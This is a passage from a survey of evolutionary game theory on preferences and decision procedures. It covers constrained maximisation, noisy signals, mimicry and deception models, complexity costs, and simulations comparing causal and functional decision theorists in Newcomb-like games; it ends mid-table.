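Constrained maximisers need the best judgement when they are rare, because they then meet many agents who might exploit them and few who would cooperate. For any fixed positive e, they cannot invade from a small enough share. Once they are common, they can keep out straightforward maximisers even if their own judgement is much poorer. If m = 0.9 and e = 0.1, their share shrinks when it is below 1/8 and grows when it is above. Populations with equally good judgement may therefore end up either cooperating or defecting, depending on their initial share of constrained maximisers.

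When e = 0, constrained maximisers do better whatever their share of the population, provided m is above zero. In the model of Dekel and his co-authors, the newcomers who invade a population of defectors are in this position, because they cooperate only when they see their own kind and never mistake anyone else for it.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), Franssen adds accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model, for instance when one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise it and defects. Suppose a constrained maximiser cooperates with probability h when it meets its own kind and with probability f when it meets a straightforward maximiser, and the two agents judge each other independently. Two constrained maximisers then each average 4 + 3h, and the condition becomes h/f > 1 + 1/r.

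The threshold is the same, even though two constrained maximisers both cooperate with probability only h². An agent that cooperates alone loses 3 but gives its partner 6, so one-sided cooperation still raises the group's average. With other payoffs, accidental exploitation could raise the threshold. Agents also can't choose h and f separately, because a more trusting agent recognises more of its own kind but also cooperates with more defectors.

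Gauthier wanted to show that a rational individual would choose to become a constrained maximiser. Franssen objects that the argument may apply only to a single agent who enters a population of rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on the same deliberation that is supposed to take r as given. The objection is weaker when the argument is read as an account of selection, because if agents inherit their dispositions, r is a fact about the current population and we can use the inequality to tell which type is growing.

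### Signals that may be wrong

Mistakes about preferences can also stabilise inefficient equilibria such as B in the first coordination game. Pardo (2015), in *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences*, attributes the instability of such equilibria at very low p to the assumption that agents never observe the wrong preferences. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017), shows that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable when signals about preferences are almost uninformative, however often agents receive those signals.

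The coordination game with payoffs 6, 0, 5 and 2 shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent receives a signal in a share f of meetings. With probability c the signal shows the opponent's true preferences, and otherwise it shows those of a random member of the population. Newcomers again play A when the signal shows a newcomer's preferences.

If signals are rare, two newcomers hardly ever both receive one in the same meeting. The pair gains 1 when a newcomer correctly recognises another, but a newcomer that mistakes a resident for a newcomer loses 2. Newcomers therefore gain only if more than two thirds of these identifications are correct, which here means that c must exceed 2/3. If agents receive signals in every meeting, newcomers often recognise each other at the same time and earn 6, so c needs to exceed only about 0.46. Below that threshold, newcomers fail at every frequency, and residents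 for whom B is always best are stable.

In this example, mistaken sightings of newcomers become rarer as newcomers do. Invasion would be harder if newcomers always recognised each other but also mistook 1% of residents for newcomers, however few newcomers there were. They would lose an average of 0.02 per meeting with a resident, and would do better than residents only once they made up more than about 0.5% of the population. The first few newcomers would do worse than residents, despite identifying 99% of residents correctly, because nearly all the individuals they took for newcomers would be residents.

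In the 2002 working version of *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues return to overconfidence and let each agent see its opponent's τ plus a random error, which cannot exceed a fixed size in either direction. They prove that the population does not converge on realists. They say the limit on the error is important because it lets agents distinguish biased opponents from unbiased ones.

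If nearly everyone is a realist with τ = 0, nearly all signals lie between −r and r, and a signal above r can only come from someone with a positive τ. If r = 0.1 and all errors between −r and r are equally likely, an agent with τ = 0.05 sends a signal above 0.1 a quarter of the time. Noise with a limited range therefore works like occasional perfect observation. If errors had no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, any signal could have come from a realist. An opponent that knew how rare biased agents were would nearly always conclude that it faced a realist, and would hardly change its effort.

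Selection may therefore favour different things in two populations whose members observe each other equally often. A rare but conclusive signal can reveal a newcomer's type, or let the newcomer recognise others of its own type, even when nearly everyone belongs to another type. A frequent but ambiguous signal may do neither, because agents who interpret it correctly also take account of how rare the newcomer's type is.

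The overconfidence results do not automatically extend to other games. When agents are unsure of each other's preferences, a game often has many equilibria close together, which is also an obstacle in infinitely repeated games. Heifetz and his co-authors therefore use an example with only one equilibrium.

### Learning from actions

Agents may not need to see each other's preferences if they can watch each other act. Heifetz and colleagues point out that when an interaction lasts several rounds, agents who simply respond to each other's last action can reach the equilibrium they would have played with full knowledge.

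In the externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1, this happens quickly. Suppose an altruist with α = 1/3 meets an own-payoff maximiser, and each expects an effort of 0.667 from the other. In the first round, the altruist chooses 0.722 and the maximiser chooses 0.667. In the second, the maximiser responds to the altruist's effort by raising its own to 0.681, without needing to know why the altruist works so hard. This is almost the 0.682 it would choose if it knew about the altruism.

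Altruism can therefore have a commitment effect in long relationships between agents who begin as strangers, though not in a single meeting. This result assumes that agents respond only to the previous round. A maximiser that looked further ahead could also choose 0.722 at first, draw more effort from its partner, and cut back in the final round.

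## Mimicry, deception and the cost of complex strategies

A maximiser acts as a mimic when it works hard at first to draw effort from its partner, then cuts back in the final round. Mimicry can also benefit the mimic in a single meeting. For example, a partner who feels no guilt can show signs of a conscience, win an investor's trust and then take her money.

An agent that can display a commitment without having it gets the benefits of commitment without the drawbacks. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit this objection to Samuelson (2001), in *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences*. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, applies it to every population whose preferences differ from fitness, arguing that an agent would do better there by looking like the residents while maximising its own payoff. Once signals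 about preferences can evolve too, "all bets are off".

An own-payoff maximiser that can pass as an altruist earns what it would earn if the altruists could not see preferences. In the externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1, that is 0.473, more than the 0.469 that altruists with α = 1/3 earn from each other. Selection therefore favours an own-payoff maximiser that mimics altruists perfectly, even in a population where everybody else's preferences are visible.

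Mimics eventually ruin the signal they exploit. The investor gets 2 from an honest partner, 0 from a mimic and 1 if she keeps her money, so she invests only while more than half of the partners who look honest are honest. If partners leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, mimics take about 17 generations to grow from 0.1% of these partners to half. Investors then keep their money, and every partner gets 1.

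### Replies to the objection

Frank answers that some signals, like the blush, are costly or hard to fake. In the investor example, faking a conscience stops being advantageous if it lowers fitness by more than 1.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, object that we cannot simply assume that people can observe one another's preferences. In a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote, they grant that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes may give clues to what somebody feels, but point out that both the signals and their connection with the feelings evolved. They add that mimicry is common among animals, and that some people live by misleading others about their intentions. They consider the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete until a single model covers the evolution of preferences, of signals about preferences, and of reactions to those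 signals.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reply that mimicry may evolve more slowly than preferences. Results that assume visible preferences would then apply to the period before a good mimic appears. This period might be long if faking a signal requires several rare mutations, but the investor example suggests it could end quickly once a mimic arrives.

### When deception takes skill

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent has a utility function over pairs of actions, as in the model of Dekel and his co-authors, and a level of cognitive skill, numbered from 1 upwards. Level 1 doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more than the one below. This is partly because brain tissue uses energy, and partly because an agent that puts effort into learning to deceive has less left for learning to solve problems it faces alone.

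When two agents of different skill levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent expect any action the deceiver chooses. The opponent then plays a best response to this false expectation. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same skill level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

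This is a powerful form of deception, because victims never become suspicious, however often deceivers have lied. Heller and Mohlin defend this assumption by supposing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears the same story often enough to learn that it is false. They expect the efficient outcomes that survive this kind of deception to survive weaker kinds too.

Suppose that all residents in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4 have level 1, cooperate, and have the aversion to exploitation described earlier. A more skilled newcomer can sometimes persuade a resident that it will cooperate, then defect and earn 10. When the deception fails, the newcomer cooperates and earns 7, as residents do with each other. On average, it earns 7 plus 3 times its chance of success, minus the cost of its skill. The numbers below are an example.

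| Newcomer's level | Cost of skill | Chance of deceiving a resident | Cost divided by chance | Newcomer's average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 4 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 2.5 | 7.40 |

The benefit of level 2 is smaller than its cost, but newcomers with level 3 get higher payoffs than the residents and spread. If the cost of level 3 were 2.8 instead of 2, their payoff would be 6.60 and they would die out.

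Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of cost divided by chance, across all levels above 1, the effective cost of deception. They prove that an efficient outcome in which both agents play the same action is stable exactly when

gain from deviating ≤ effective cost of deception.

The gain from deviating is the most an agent could add to its fitness by changing its action while its opponent's action stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gain is 3. The proof requires an action that keeps any opponent's payoff below the efficient one, such as defecting in the prisoner's dilemma or flooding the market in the two-firm example.

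They also prove that, in almost every game with finitely many actions, only efficient outcomes can be stable. This part of the argument uses another secret handshake. If the most skilled residents play inefficiently with each other, newcomers with the same skill can play efficiently among themselves and copy the residents in every other encounter. So even if deception takes little effort and always works, it cannot make an inefficient outcome stable.

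An outcome is efficient here if no other outcome has higher total fitness, including outcomes in which the two agents act differently. This is stricter than Dekel et al.'s definition, because Heller and Mohlin let newcomers of several types enter together. In one variant of an earlier game, two agents earned 15 each if they chose different actions but averaged at most 11.25 if they used the same strategy. The 11.25 outcome is stable under Dekel et al.'s test, but under Heller and Mohlin's, newcomers of different types can divide the two actions between them and earn 15, so the game has no stable outcome.

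### What the deception model leaves open

An efficient outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium, such as both playing a in the coordination game, is stable at any effective cost of deception, because deceivers have nothing to gain. The prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome if the effective cost of deception is below 3. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population might cycle forever. Deceivers would spread among naive cooperators, and a period of mixed skill and inefficient play would follow before naive cooperators returned.

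When cooperation is stable, every agent has level 1, since a higher level would lower an agent's payoff and give it an ability it could not use profitably. In other games, skill can spread without benefiting anybody. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose that level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and always outwits level 1, while level 3 lowers it by more than 2. If 99% of agents have level 2 and the rest have level 1, a level-1 agent loses 99% of its games and averages −0.99. A level-2 agent wins 1% of its games and averages 0 in the rest, so its average is also −0.99 after subtracting 1 for its skill. Heller and Mohlin show that this population is stable, although everyone would average 0 if all agents had level 1.

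The model meets only part of Robson and Samuelson's demand. Skill determines who can deceive whom, but the model assumes without explanation that agents of equal skill always see each other's preferences. If the probability that they do is below 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable however costly deception is, as in the models without deception. The efficiency requirement is more robust, since a somewhat weaker version still applies to the most skilled residents whenever the probability of observation is above zero.

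Skill can also protect against deception if preferences may depend on the opponent's type, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model. Residents might then all have a level above 1, because higher levels are harder to deceive. This can make an outcome stable if the skill lowers fitness by less than the outcome gives above the minmax value, and if deceiving agents of that level lowers fitness by more than deviating raises it. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore each give up as much as 3 units of fitness for protection. But if each extra step of deception lowers fitness by little enough, a stable outcome in which everybody plays the same action must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

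### Agents that ignore what they see

Mimics profit because other agents respond to what they see. An agent can avoid this manipulation by not responding. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let two kinds of agent compete. Responsive agents have some value of α and choose the best response to each opponent, as before. Fixed-action agents always take the same action, which their opponents know.

Altruists can invade a population of own-payoff maximisers only because the maximisers respond to the altruists' hard work. Suppose instead that, in the externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1, the residents always choose the maximisers' usual effort of 0.667, whatever their opponent is like. An altruist then earns only 0.441, the same as if its preferences were hidden, because the residents can see those preferences but don't react to them.

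DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that two kinds of population resist invasion in this game. One consists of fixed-action agents that play the Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, here 0.667. The other consists of responsive agents with the stable value of α, here 1/3. But each resists only in the weak sense that no newcomer does better than the residents. Some newcomers do equally well and may spread by chance:

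- Own-payoff maximisers can drift into the population that always chooses 0.667. When they make up more than about 63% of it, enough agents respond to altruism for altruists to invade.
- Agents that always choose 0.75 can drift into the population of altruists. When they make up more than about half of it, enough agents ignore what they see for own-payoff maximisers to invade.

### A small cost of thinking

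Unlike a fixed-action agent, a responsive agent has to work out a best response to each opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty from the fitness of every responsive agent. They prove that the fixed Nash action then becomes the only stable strategy in a single game, however small the penalty.

Altruists and agents that always choose 0.75 choose the same effort whenever they meet, so a penalty for thinking breaks the tie between them and the fixed-action agents take over at first. That population is not stable either, because a lower fixed effort still yields a higher payoff until everyone chooses 0.667. Own-payoff maximisers would also choose 0.667 there, but they would incur the penalty for calculations that never change their choice.

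A tiny penalty for thinking can determine which strategy prevails, but the change may be slow. If the penalty is 0.00001, agents that always choose 0.75 need about 320,000 generations to grow from 0.1% to half of a population otherwise made up of altruists. The population or its environment could easily change in other ways during that time.

### Many games, one rule

Fixed actions have a disadvantage that the result for a single game leaves out. An agent that relies on them must learn a suitable action for each kind of game it meets and recognise which game it is in, while a responsive agent can apply the same α to all of them.

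Samuelson describes an earlier model of his in which agents appear to care about fairness because they limit their reasoning. Agents play an ultimatum game (the food-division game described earlier), a longer bargaining game with alternating offers, and a tournament that represents the rest of life and keeps reasoning useful. Distinguishing more situations lowers fitness, so an agent may treat the ultimatum game like the longer bargaining game, where refusing a poor offer can make sense. It would then reject low offers without disliking unfairness. Samuelson notes that a general dislike of inequality would lead people to reject similar offers in the best-shot game, another experiment, and that the evidence suggests they do not.

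DiGiovanni and colleagues study the same kind of saving when preferences can evolve. A fixed-action agent incurs a penalty for each different action it uses. A responsive agent incurs the penalty once, for its α, plus a further penalty of 0.00001 for optimising. If the penalty per action or α is 0.001 and there are two games, an agent with a separate action for each game incurs a total of 0.002, and a responsive agent incurs 0.00101.

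DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this trade-off by simulation, using two externality games with m = 1 and different values of k. Each population had 10 agents. Each agent was equally likely to start as responsive or with fixed actions, and its α or its actions were drawn at random. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually picked another member of the population and switched to the strategy that would do best against it. Occasionally it switched at random instead. The chance of a random switch was 1% in the first round and fell to zero soon after round 20, so a run contained fewer than one on average. They say that the procedure describes learning within a lifetime better than it describes genetic inheritance. It gives little information about how a population would withstand a steady supply of mutants.

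In the first experiment, the penalty was 0.001. Agents spent half their time in a game with almost no interaction (k = 0.001) and half in a game whose k varied between runs, from −0.9 to 0.9. Responsive agents took over in nearly every case. They were altruistic when the second game's k was clearly positive and spiteful when it was clearly negative, and a stronger interaction gave a larger α. When that k was between −0.1 and 0.1, the surviving α was close to zero. At k = −0.01, the two games were so alike that agents with a single fixed action for both took over instead.

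### How the mix of games sets altruism and spite

In the second experiment, the penalty was 0.002 and agents divided their time between a game with rivals and a game with partners. When k was −0.5 for rivals and 0.5 for partners, a larger share of rival games lowered α, as expected, but an equal split produced altruists.

The formulas for the externality game explain this bias. In a population of own-payoff maximisers who choose effort a, a newcomer with a small α gains about

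α·k³a²/(4 − k²).

The maximisers choose an effort of 0.667 with partners and 0.4 with rivals. Since the gain depends on the square of effort, a little altruism is worth about 2.8 times as much with partners as the same amount of spite is worth with rivals. The two effects cancel when about 74% of games are with rivals. In the simulations, α had already fallen to 0.0004 at 70%.

If one game has much stronger effects than the other, it can dominate even when it is uncommon. With k = −0.75 for rivals and 0.05 for partners, agents became spiteful even when only a small share of games were with rivals, and α hardly changed once that share passed about 10%. This is because, by the same formula, the gain from spite in the strong game is about 2,000 times the gain from altruism in the weak one. When k is close to zero, spite neither helps nor harms an agent much. The stable α is about −0.26 when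 10% of games are with rivals and −0.27 when all of them are. DiGiovanni and colleagues found the opposite pattern with k = −0.05 and 0.75, where a small share of strongly cooperative games was enough to produce marked altruism.

The surviving preference can therefore be a poor guide to the games agents usually play. A population might be spiteful because of a rivalry that accounts for only a tenth of its encounters. But an even rarer game may not have this influence. When one of the two games took up 0.005% of agents' time, a single fixed action took over, because agents had too little to gain from adapting to both.

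### How large the costs must be

These results depend on the penalty for each extra action. In each experiment, DiGiovanni and colleagues set it at roughly the smallest value that made responsive agents take over almost every time. They also varied it in games with k = −0.5 and 0.5. With no penalty, most populations ended up playing the Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. At intermediate values, populations often alternated between own-payoff maximisers and fixed-action agents. A penalty of 0.0015 was enough for responsive agents to take over at every mix of games the researchers tried.

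When the two games are equally common, the stable α is about 0.15. A fixed-action newcomer that chose the best effort for each game would have an average payoff about 0.0014 higher than these altruists, before the complexity penalty. The newcomer needs two actions, while the altruists need only one value of α, so we estimate that the penalty must exceed roughly 0.0014 to keep the newcomer out. When 90% of games are with rivals, one α suits nearly all encounters, and this threshold falls to about 0.0004. In the simulations, too, the penalty had to be largest near an equal split.

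A penalty of 0.002 is less than 1% of what agents earn in an equal mix of these games, but it is 200 times the assumed cost of optimising. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They defend it with a 1996 argument by the economist David Cooper that the cost of acquiring a general ability can be treated as negligible, while the repeated cost of learning and choosing among special rules cannot. The argument makes a high ratio plausible, but neither the penalty nor the cost of optimising is based on measurement.

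With more games, a smaller penalty could be enough to favour the responsive agent. If agents met 20 equally common games that each called for a different action, a fixed-action agent would incur the penalty 20 times and a responsive agent once. If adapting to each game were still worth 0.0014 on average, a penalty of about 0.00007 would be enough. A fixed-action agent could reduce its total penalty by using the same action in similar games, so the number of games matters less than how much they differ.

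Complexity costs do not always raise a population's total payoff. In the games with k = −0.5 and 0.5, populations of responsive agents had the highest total payoffs when up to 70% of games were with rivals. When 90% of games were with rivals, the responsive agents that took over were spiteful, and total payoffs were close to the lowest in any of the runs.

### Why a secret handshake may cost too much

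The altruists in these simulations are inefficient, so without complexity costs, newcomers using a secret handshake could invade. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a handshake has a higher complexity cost than either a fixed action or a responsive strategy, because newcomers using a handshake must select different equilibria with different opponents.

Against residents that always choose 0.667, a newcomer can earn at most 0.444 before costs, which is what the residents earn. Any extra cost therefore makes a rare newcomer earn less than the residents. This proves that, in a single game, newcomers using handshakes cannot invade a population that plays the fixed Nash action. DiGiovanni and colleagues only conjecture that a large enough cost would also protect altruists and spiteful agents that play several games. They also argue that the same objection applies to Heller and Mohlin's efficiency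 result. Skill is costly in that model, but newcomers with the same skill as the residents can use a handshake at no extra cost.

If the handshake lowers newcomers' payoff only slightly, residents have limited protection against them. Two newcomers who meet can each choose an effort of 1 and earn 0.5. If the handshake lowers their payoff by 0.002, newcomers do better than residents once they make up more than about 3.6% of the population. They could reach that share by chance in a small population, or they could succeed without reaching it by meeting each other more often than they would under random matching.

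A handshake also may not be so complex. Responsive agents already behave differently with different opponents. A newcomer that imitated the residents in each game, and needed special instructions only for its own kind, might need few extra parameters however many games it played. As the number of games grew, the handshake would then help in more of them while adding roughly the same complexity.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that complexity costs could also weaken moralistic strategies, which punish uncooperative agents and anyone who fails to punish them. Such strategies can sustain almost any custom, much like the discriminating preferences that Herold and Kuzmics study. But an agent that uses one must know what counts as cooperation and punishment in every game. If obeying the custom yields only a slightly higher payoff than being punished, a simpler agent that ignores the custom could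 gain enough from lower complexity costs to invade.

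## Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists in competing populations

In the models so far, agents differ in their preferences, skills or habits but weigh their options in the same way. To learn whether selection favours a decision procedure, we can instead give agents the same preferences but different procedures, and let them compete. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between CDT and FDT agents. Both kinds care only about their own payoff, which is also their fitness. Topper left out EDT, which he considers unpopular and prone to confuse correlation with causation.

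### A prisoner's dilemma with a fallible signal

The first simulation uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4. A population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and unconditional cooperators. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them and removes 1%. Agents with high payoffs are more likely to be copied, and those with low payoffs are more likely to be removed. The program also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

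Before each game, each agent receives a signal about the other's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and shows each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. CDT agents defect whatever the signal, because defecting gives a payoff 3 higher against any opponent.

An FDT agent combines the signal with the share of each type in the population to estimate its opponent's type. It also assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. When the signal shows an FDT agent, it therefore expects 6.16 from cooperating and 4.30 from defecting, so it cooperates. When the signal shows either of the other types, it defects, because those opponents' choices don't depend on its own.

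These are the average payoffs in the first generation, when all three types are equally common.

| | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| **CDT** | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the first two types, because they sometimes mistake an opponent for another FDT agent and cooperate. They more than make up for this by recognising and cooperating with each other, as if by a secret handshake, and they came to dominate the population.

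Topper then weakened the signal and ran the simulation for 2,000 generations. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected, so they did no better than CDT agents. When it was right about 65% of the time, they eventually took over. The change comes there because, by his formula, once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, FDT agents gain by cooperating only if the signal is right more than 64% of the time. He also ran six simulations with random payoffs that still formed a prisoner's dilemma, and reports that FDT did well in these too.

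In another set of runs, CDT agents began with a large majority. FDT agents still took over within 1,500 generations, but only with mutation. When Topper set the mutation rate to zero, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed near 9 to 1. He says that FDT agents begin to cooperate with each other once the two types are about equally common. Until then, both types always defect and earn the same, so selection favours neither. Mutation brings their shares together because it creates equal numbers of each type, whatever their payoffs.

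This result does not fit a signal that is right 90% of the time. With such a signal, Topper's formula implies that FDT agents should start cooperating when they make up about 6.5% of a population whose other members defect. At 10%, they would have a small advantage and could spread without mutation. The formula gives a threshold near one half if the signal is right about 65% of the time, so these runs may have used a weaker signal.

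### Two more games

Topper's second game is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects that the agent would leave the small box behind if it saw that both were full. Topper points out that this has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent decides whether to pay knowing that the driver has already rescued it.

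The simulation had 3,000 agents, half of each type, and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. The large box held 10,000 when full and the small one always held 1,000. An FDT agent leaves the small box and averages

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910,

because if the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty, the agent can see this and takes the small one. A CDT agent takes whatever is there and averages

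0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

FDT agents took over so quickly that a population consisting entirely of CDT agents at the start looked no different after 200 generations.

If the large box can hold H and the small one holds L, FDT agents have an advantage when the predictor's accuracy exceeds H/(2H − L). This threshold is about 53% for the amounts above, and 67% if the small box holds half as much as the large one. Below it, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the types tie. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs with random amounts and random accuracy above 50%.

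EDT agents could probably have cooperated with their own type in the prisoner's dilemma, as FDT agents do. In the game with transparent boxes, they would probably have taken both boxes, as CDT agents do, for the same reason that they keep the money in Parfit's hitchhiker.

In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the best guess is the one closest to two thirds of the average. A third of the 10,000 agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. After the random guessers almost disappear, the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, even if CDT agents start as 80% of it.

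Topper's CDT agents do badly here because he models them as working out what the random guessers and the FDT agents will do, but ignoring other CDT agents. He concedes that this is "rather shallow" and that CDT agents could model each other. If they did so correctly, CDT and FDT agents would all guess 20, two thirds of the resulting average of 30, and tie. No single guess noticeably changes the average of 10,000 guesses, so an agent with accurate beliefs gains nothing from treating other guesses as linked to its own. The contest therefore shows that a false belief about other agents leads to worse guesses, and gives little evidence about CDT itself.

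### A mimic of FDT agents

Topper concludes from the prisoner's dilemma that "FDT is invulnerable to invasion while CDT is not," but the simulation tests this only against the types of agent it includes. A defector among FDT agents earns 4.3, while FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other, so defectors cannot invade. But defectors in the simulation pass for FDT agents only 5% of the time.

Topper did not include a mimic, but we can calculate how one would do. Suppose it always defects but produces the FDT signal 90% of the time, as a real FDT agent does. When an FDT agent sees that signal, it cooperates and the mimic gets 10. Otherwise the mimic gets 4, so its average against FDT agents is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

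| | Against FDT | Against mimics |
|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| **Mimic** | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Mimics earn 2.7 more than FDT agents against either opponent, so they can invade and keep spreading. Under Topper's rules for births and deaths, they would take roughly 900 generations to grow from 0.1% of the population to 44%. A rare mimic does better than the residents if it passes for an FDT agent in more than 45% of its meetings.

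FDT agents know the share of each type, so as mimics spread, they treat an FDT signal as weaker evidence that the opponent is an FDT agent. If FDT agents make up a share f of the population and mimics the rest, an FDT agent that sees this signal expects 1 + 5.4f from cooperating and 4 from defecting. It therefore stops cooperating when f falls below about 56%. Everybody then defects and earns 4, as in a population of CDT agents. If the FDT share later drifts above 56%, cooperation resumes and mimics gain again.

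Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose a policy for all possible signals at once. Cooperation would last slightly longer under this version, because a policy of cooperating on the FDT signal brings an agent some extra payoff when it misreads its opponent and defects while the opponent cooperates. With this payoff included, the agent expects 1.3 + 5.4f from the policy, so it keeps cooperating until mimics reach 50%.

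Topper also argues that FDT agents can never do worse than CDT agents, because they cooperate only when they expect to gain by it. But an agent can gain by cooperating and still do worse than its rivals if they gain more. At f = 0.8, an FDT agent that sees the FDT signal expects 5.3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Its cooperation helps mimics more than it helps FDT agents, so FDT agents become a smaller share of the population.

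The original result returns if FDT agents find a test that mimics rarely pass, or if the signal shows what an agent is about to do instead of what type it is. A mimic cannot fake the second kind of signal in the model, because an agent about to defect produces a defector's signal. But agents with other decision procedures could then earn trust too, if they were about to cooperate.

### Newcomb's problem as an evolutionary game

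Economists studied competition between ways of reasoning in Newcomb's problem well before these simulations. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from two populations, predictors and the people whose choices they predict. The predictors can observe a person's type. People who use the Backtracking Principle consider their own predictability when they calculate expected utility and take one box, while those who use the Disconnection Principle ignore it and take both. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours backtrackers as long as people are predictable.

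With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000, and a predictor that reads types correctly with probability p, backtrackers average $1,000,000 × p and the others average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Backtrackers do better if p is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Albert and Heiner use an explicit causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual causal assumptions. A person's type can influence both the earlier prediction and the later choice, so backtracking does not require a present choice to change the past.

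The advantage still depends on predictors' ability to recognise types, as it does with visible preferences. A two-boxer that predictors always mistook for a backtracker would get $1,001,000. We also can't infer from this result whether selection favours EDT or FDT, because agents following either take one box.

Not everyone would accept that the winning procedure is the rational one. Topper would choose whichever theory gets the most utility, and he hopes that simulations will help dissolve disputes about what rationality means. The philosopher Schwarz agrees that one-boxers usually end up richer but still calls two-boxing the rational choice, so a simulation confirming this cannot settle his dispute with defenders of FDT.

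### Different procedures, same behaviour

As with the altruists and evidential agents compared earlier, selection cannot separate agents that behave alike. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, at least three quite different agents cooperate with their own kind and defect against known defectors:

- An own-payoff maximiser that follows FDT cooperates because its copy's choice depends on the same procedure.
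- A CDT agent that attaches 4 extra units of utility to mutual cooperation values it at 11, more than the 10 it could get by defecting, so it cooperates when it expects its partner to do so.
- A fixed conditional cooperator follows the rule "cooperate with your own kind, defect against everyone else" without calculating anything.

Each type gets a payoff of 7 against its own kind and 4 against defectors. If those are the only encounters, selection favours no type over another. Topper suggests that people may have evolved norms such as honour because others can partly read their intentions. That could be true even if everyone follows CDT, since a dislike of breaking promises would make them behave the same way.

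To separate the three types, we need a problem that gives them different reasons to act. Suppose two agents of the same type, who know they are exact copies, can also pool their resources. Each entry is the fitness of the agent whose choice labels the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Defect** | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| **Pool** | 5 | 0 | 9 |

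The fixed conditional cooperator cooperates and earns 7. The CDT agent compares its options while holding its partner's choice constant. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 7 + 4 = 11 and defecting at 12. Even if it also attaches 4 extra units to mutual pooling, it still prefers defecting against a pooler, which it values at 14, to pooling, which it values at 13. It therefore defects whatever it expects its partner to do, and earns 4. The FDT agent compares only the outcomes in which both copies do the same thing. Mutual cooperation is worth 7, mutual defection 4 and mutual pooling 9, so it pools and earns 9. If agents met this problem often enough, selection would favour FDT over the other two.

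But selection would favour FDT only over these particular rivals. A CDT agent with a different preference would also pool. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1 values each strategy by the payoff it would earn if both agents used it, so it pools because 9 is the highest of the three values. If it had this preference only when it met its own type, and cared only about its own payoff when it met others, it would match the FDT agent in both games.

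Newcomb's problem would distinguish the CDT agent from the FDT agent, because the CDT agent has no partner there and takes both boxes. It would take only one box if it also acquired a strong enough dislike of taking the small one. For any list of problems, we can describe preferences that make a CDT agent behave like an FDT agent in all of them. So when FDT agents win a simulation, this shows that selection favours their behaviour over that of the rivals the modeller included.

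As the list grows, the CDT agent needs more special tastes, whereas the FDT agent uses one rule. If each extra taste lowered fitness slightly, as extra actions do in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a longer list could favour FDT. But an FDT agent must know which choices and predictions depend on its own procedure, and nobody has a general method for working this out. In Topper's simulations, the program supplies this knowledge with no fitness penalty.

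Behaviour can be just as poor a guide to whether an agent follows CDT or EDT. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies agents who think about Newcomb's problem in stages. He argues that, in some forms of deliberation, an agent who examines its own beliefs and desires can break the correlation between its act and the state of the world, and that EDT then recommends the same act as CDT. An agent that takes both boxes might therefore be following EDT.

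### Does natural selection lead to a particular decision theory?

These models compare a few procedures in a few games, while other arguments start from natural selection in general. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether selection would favour organisms that revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. His example is an animal looking for food where there may be a snake or a leopard. The table gives the number of offspring the animal can expect from each action, with the probability of each situation in brackets.

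| | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
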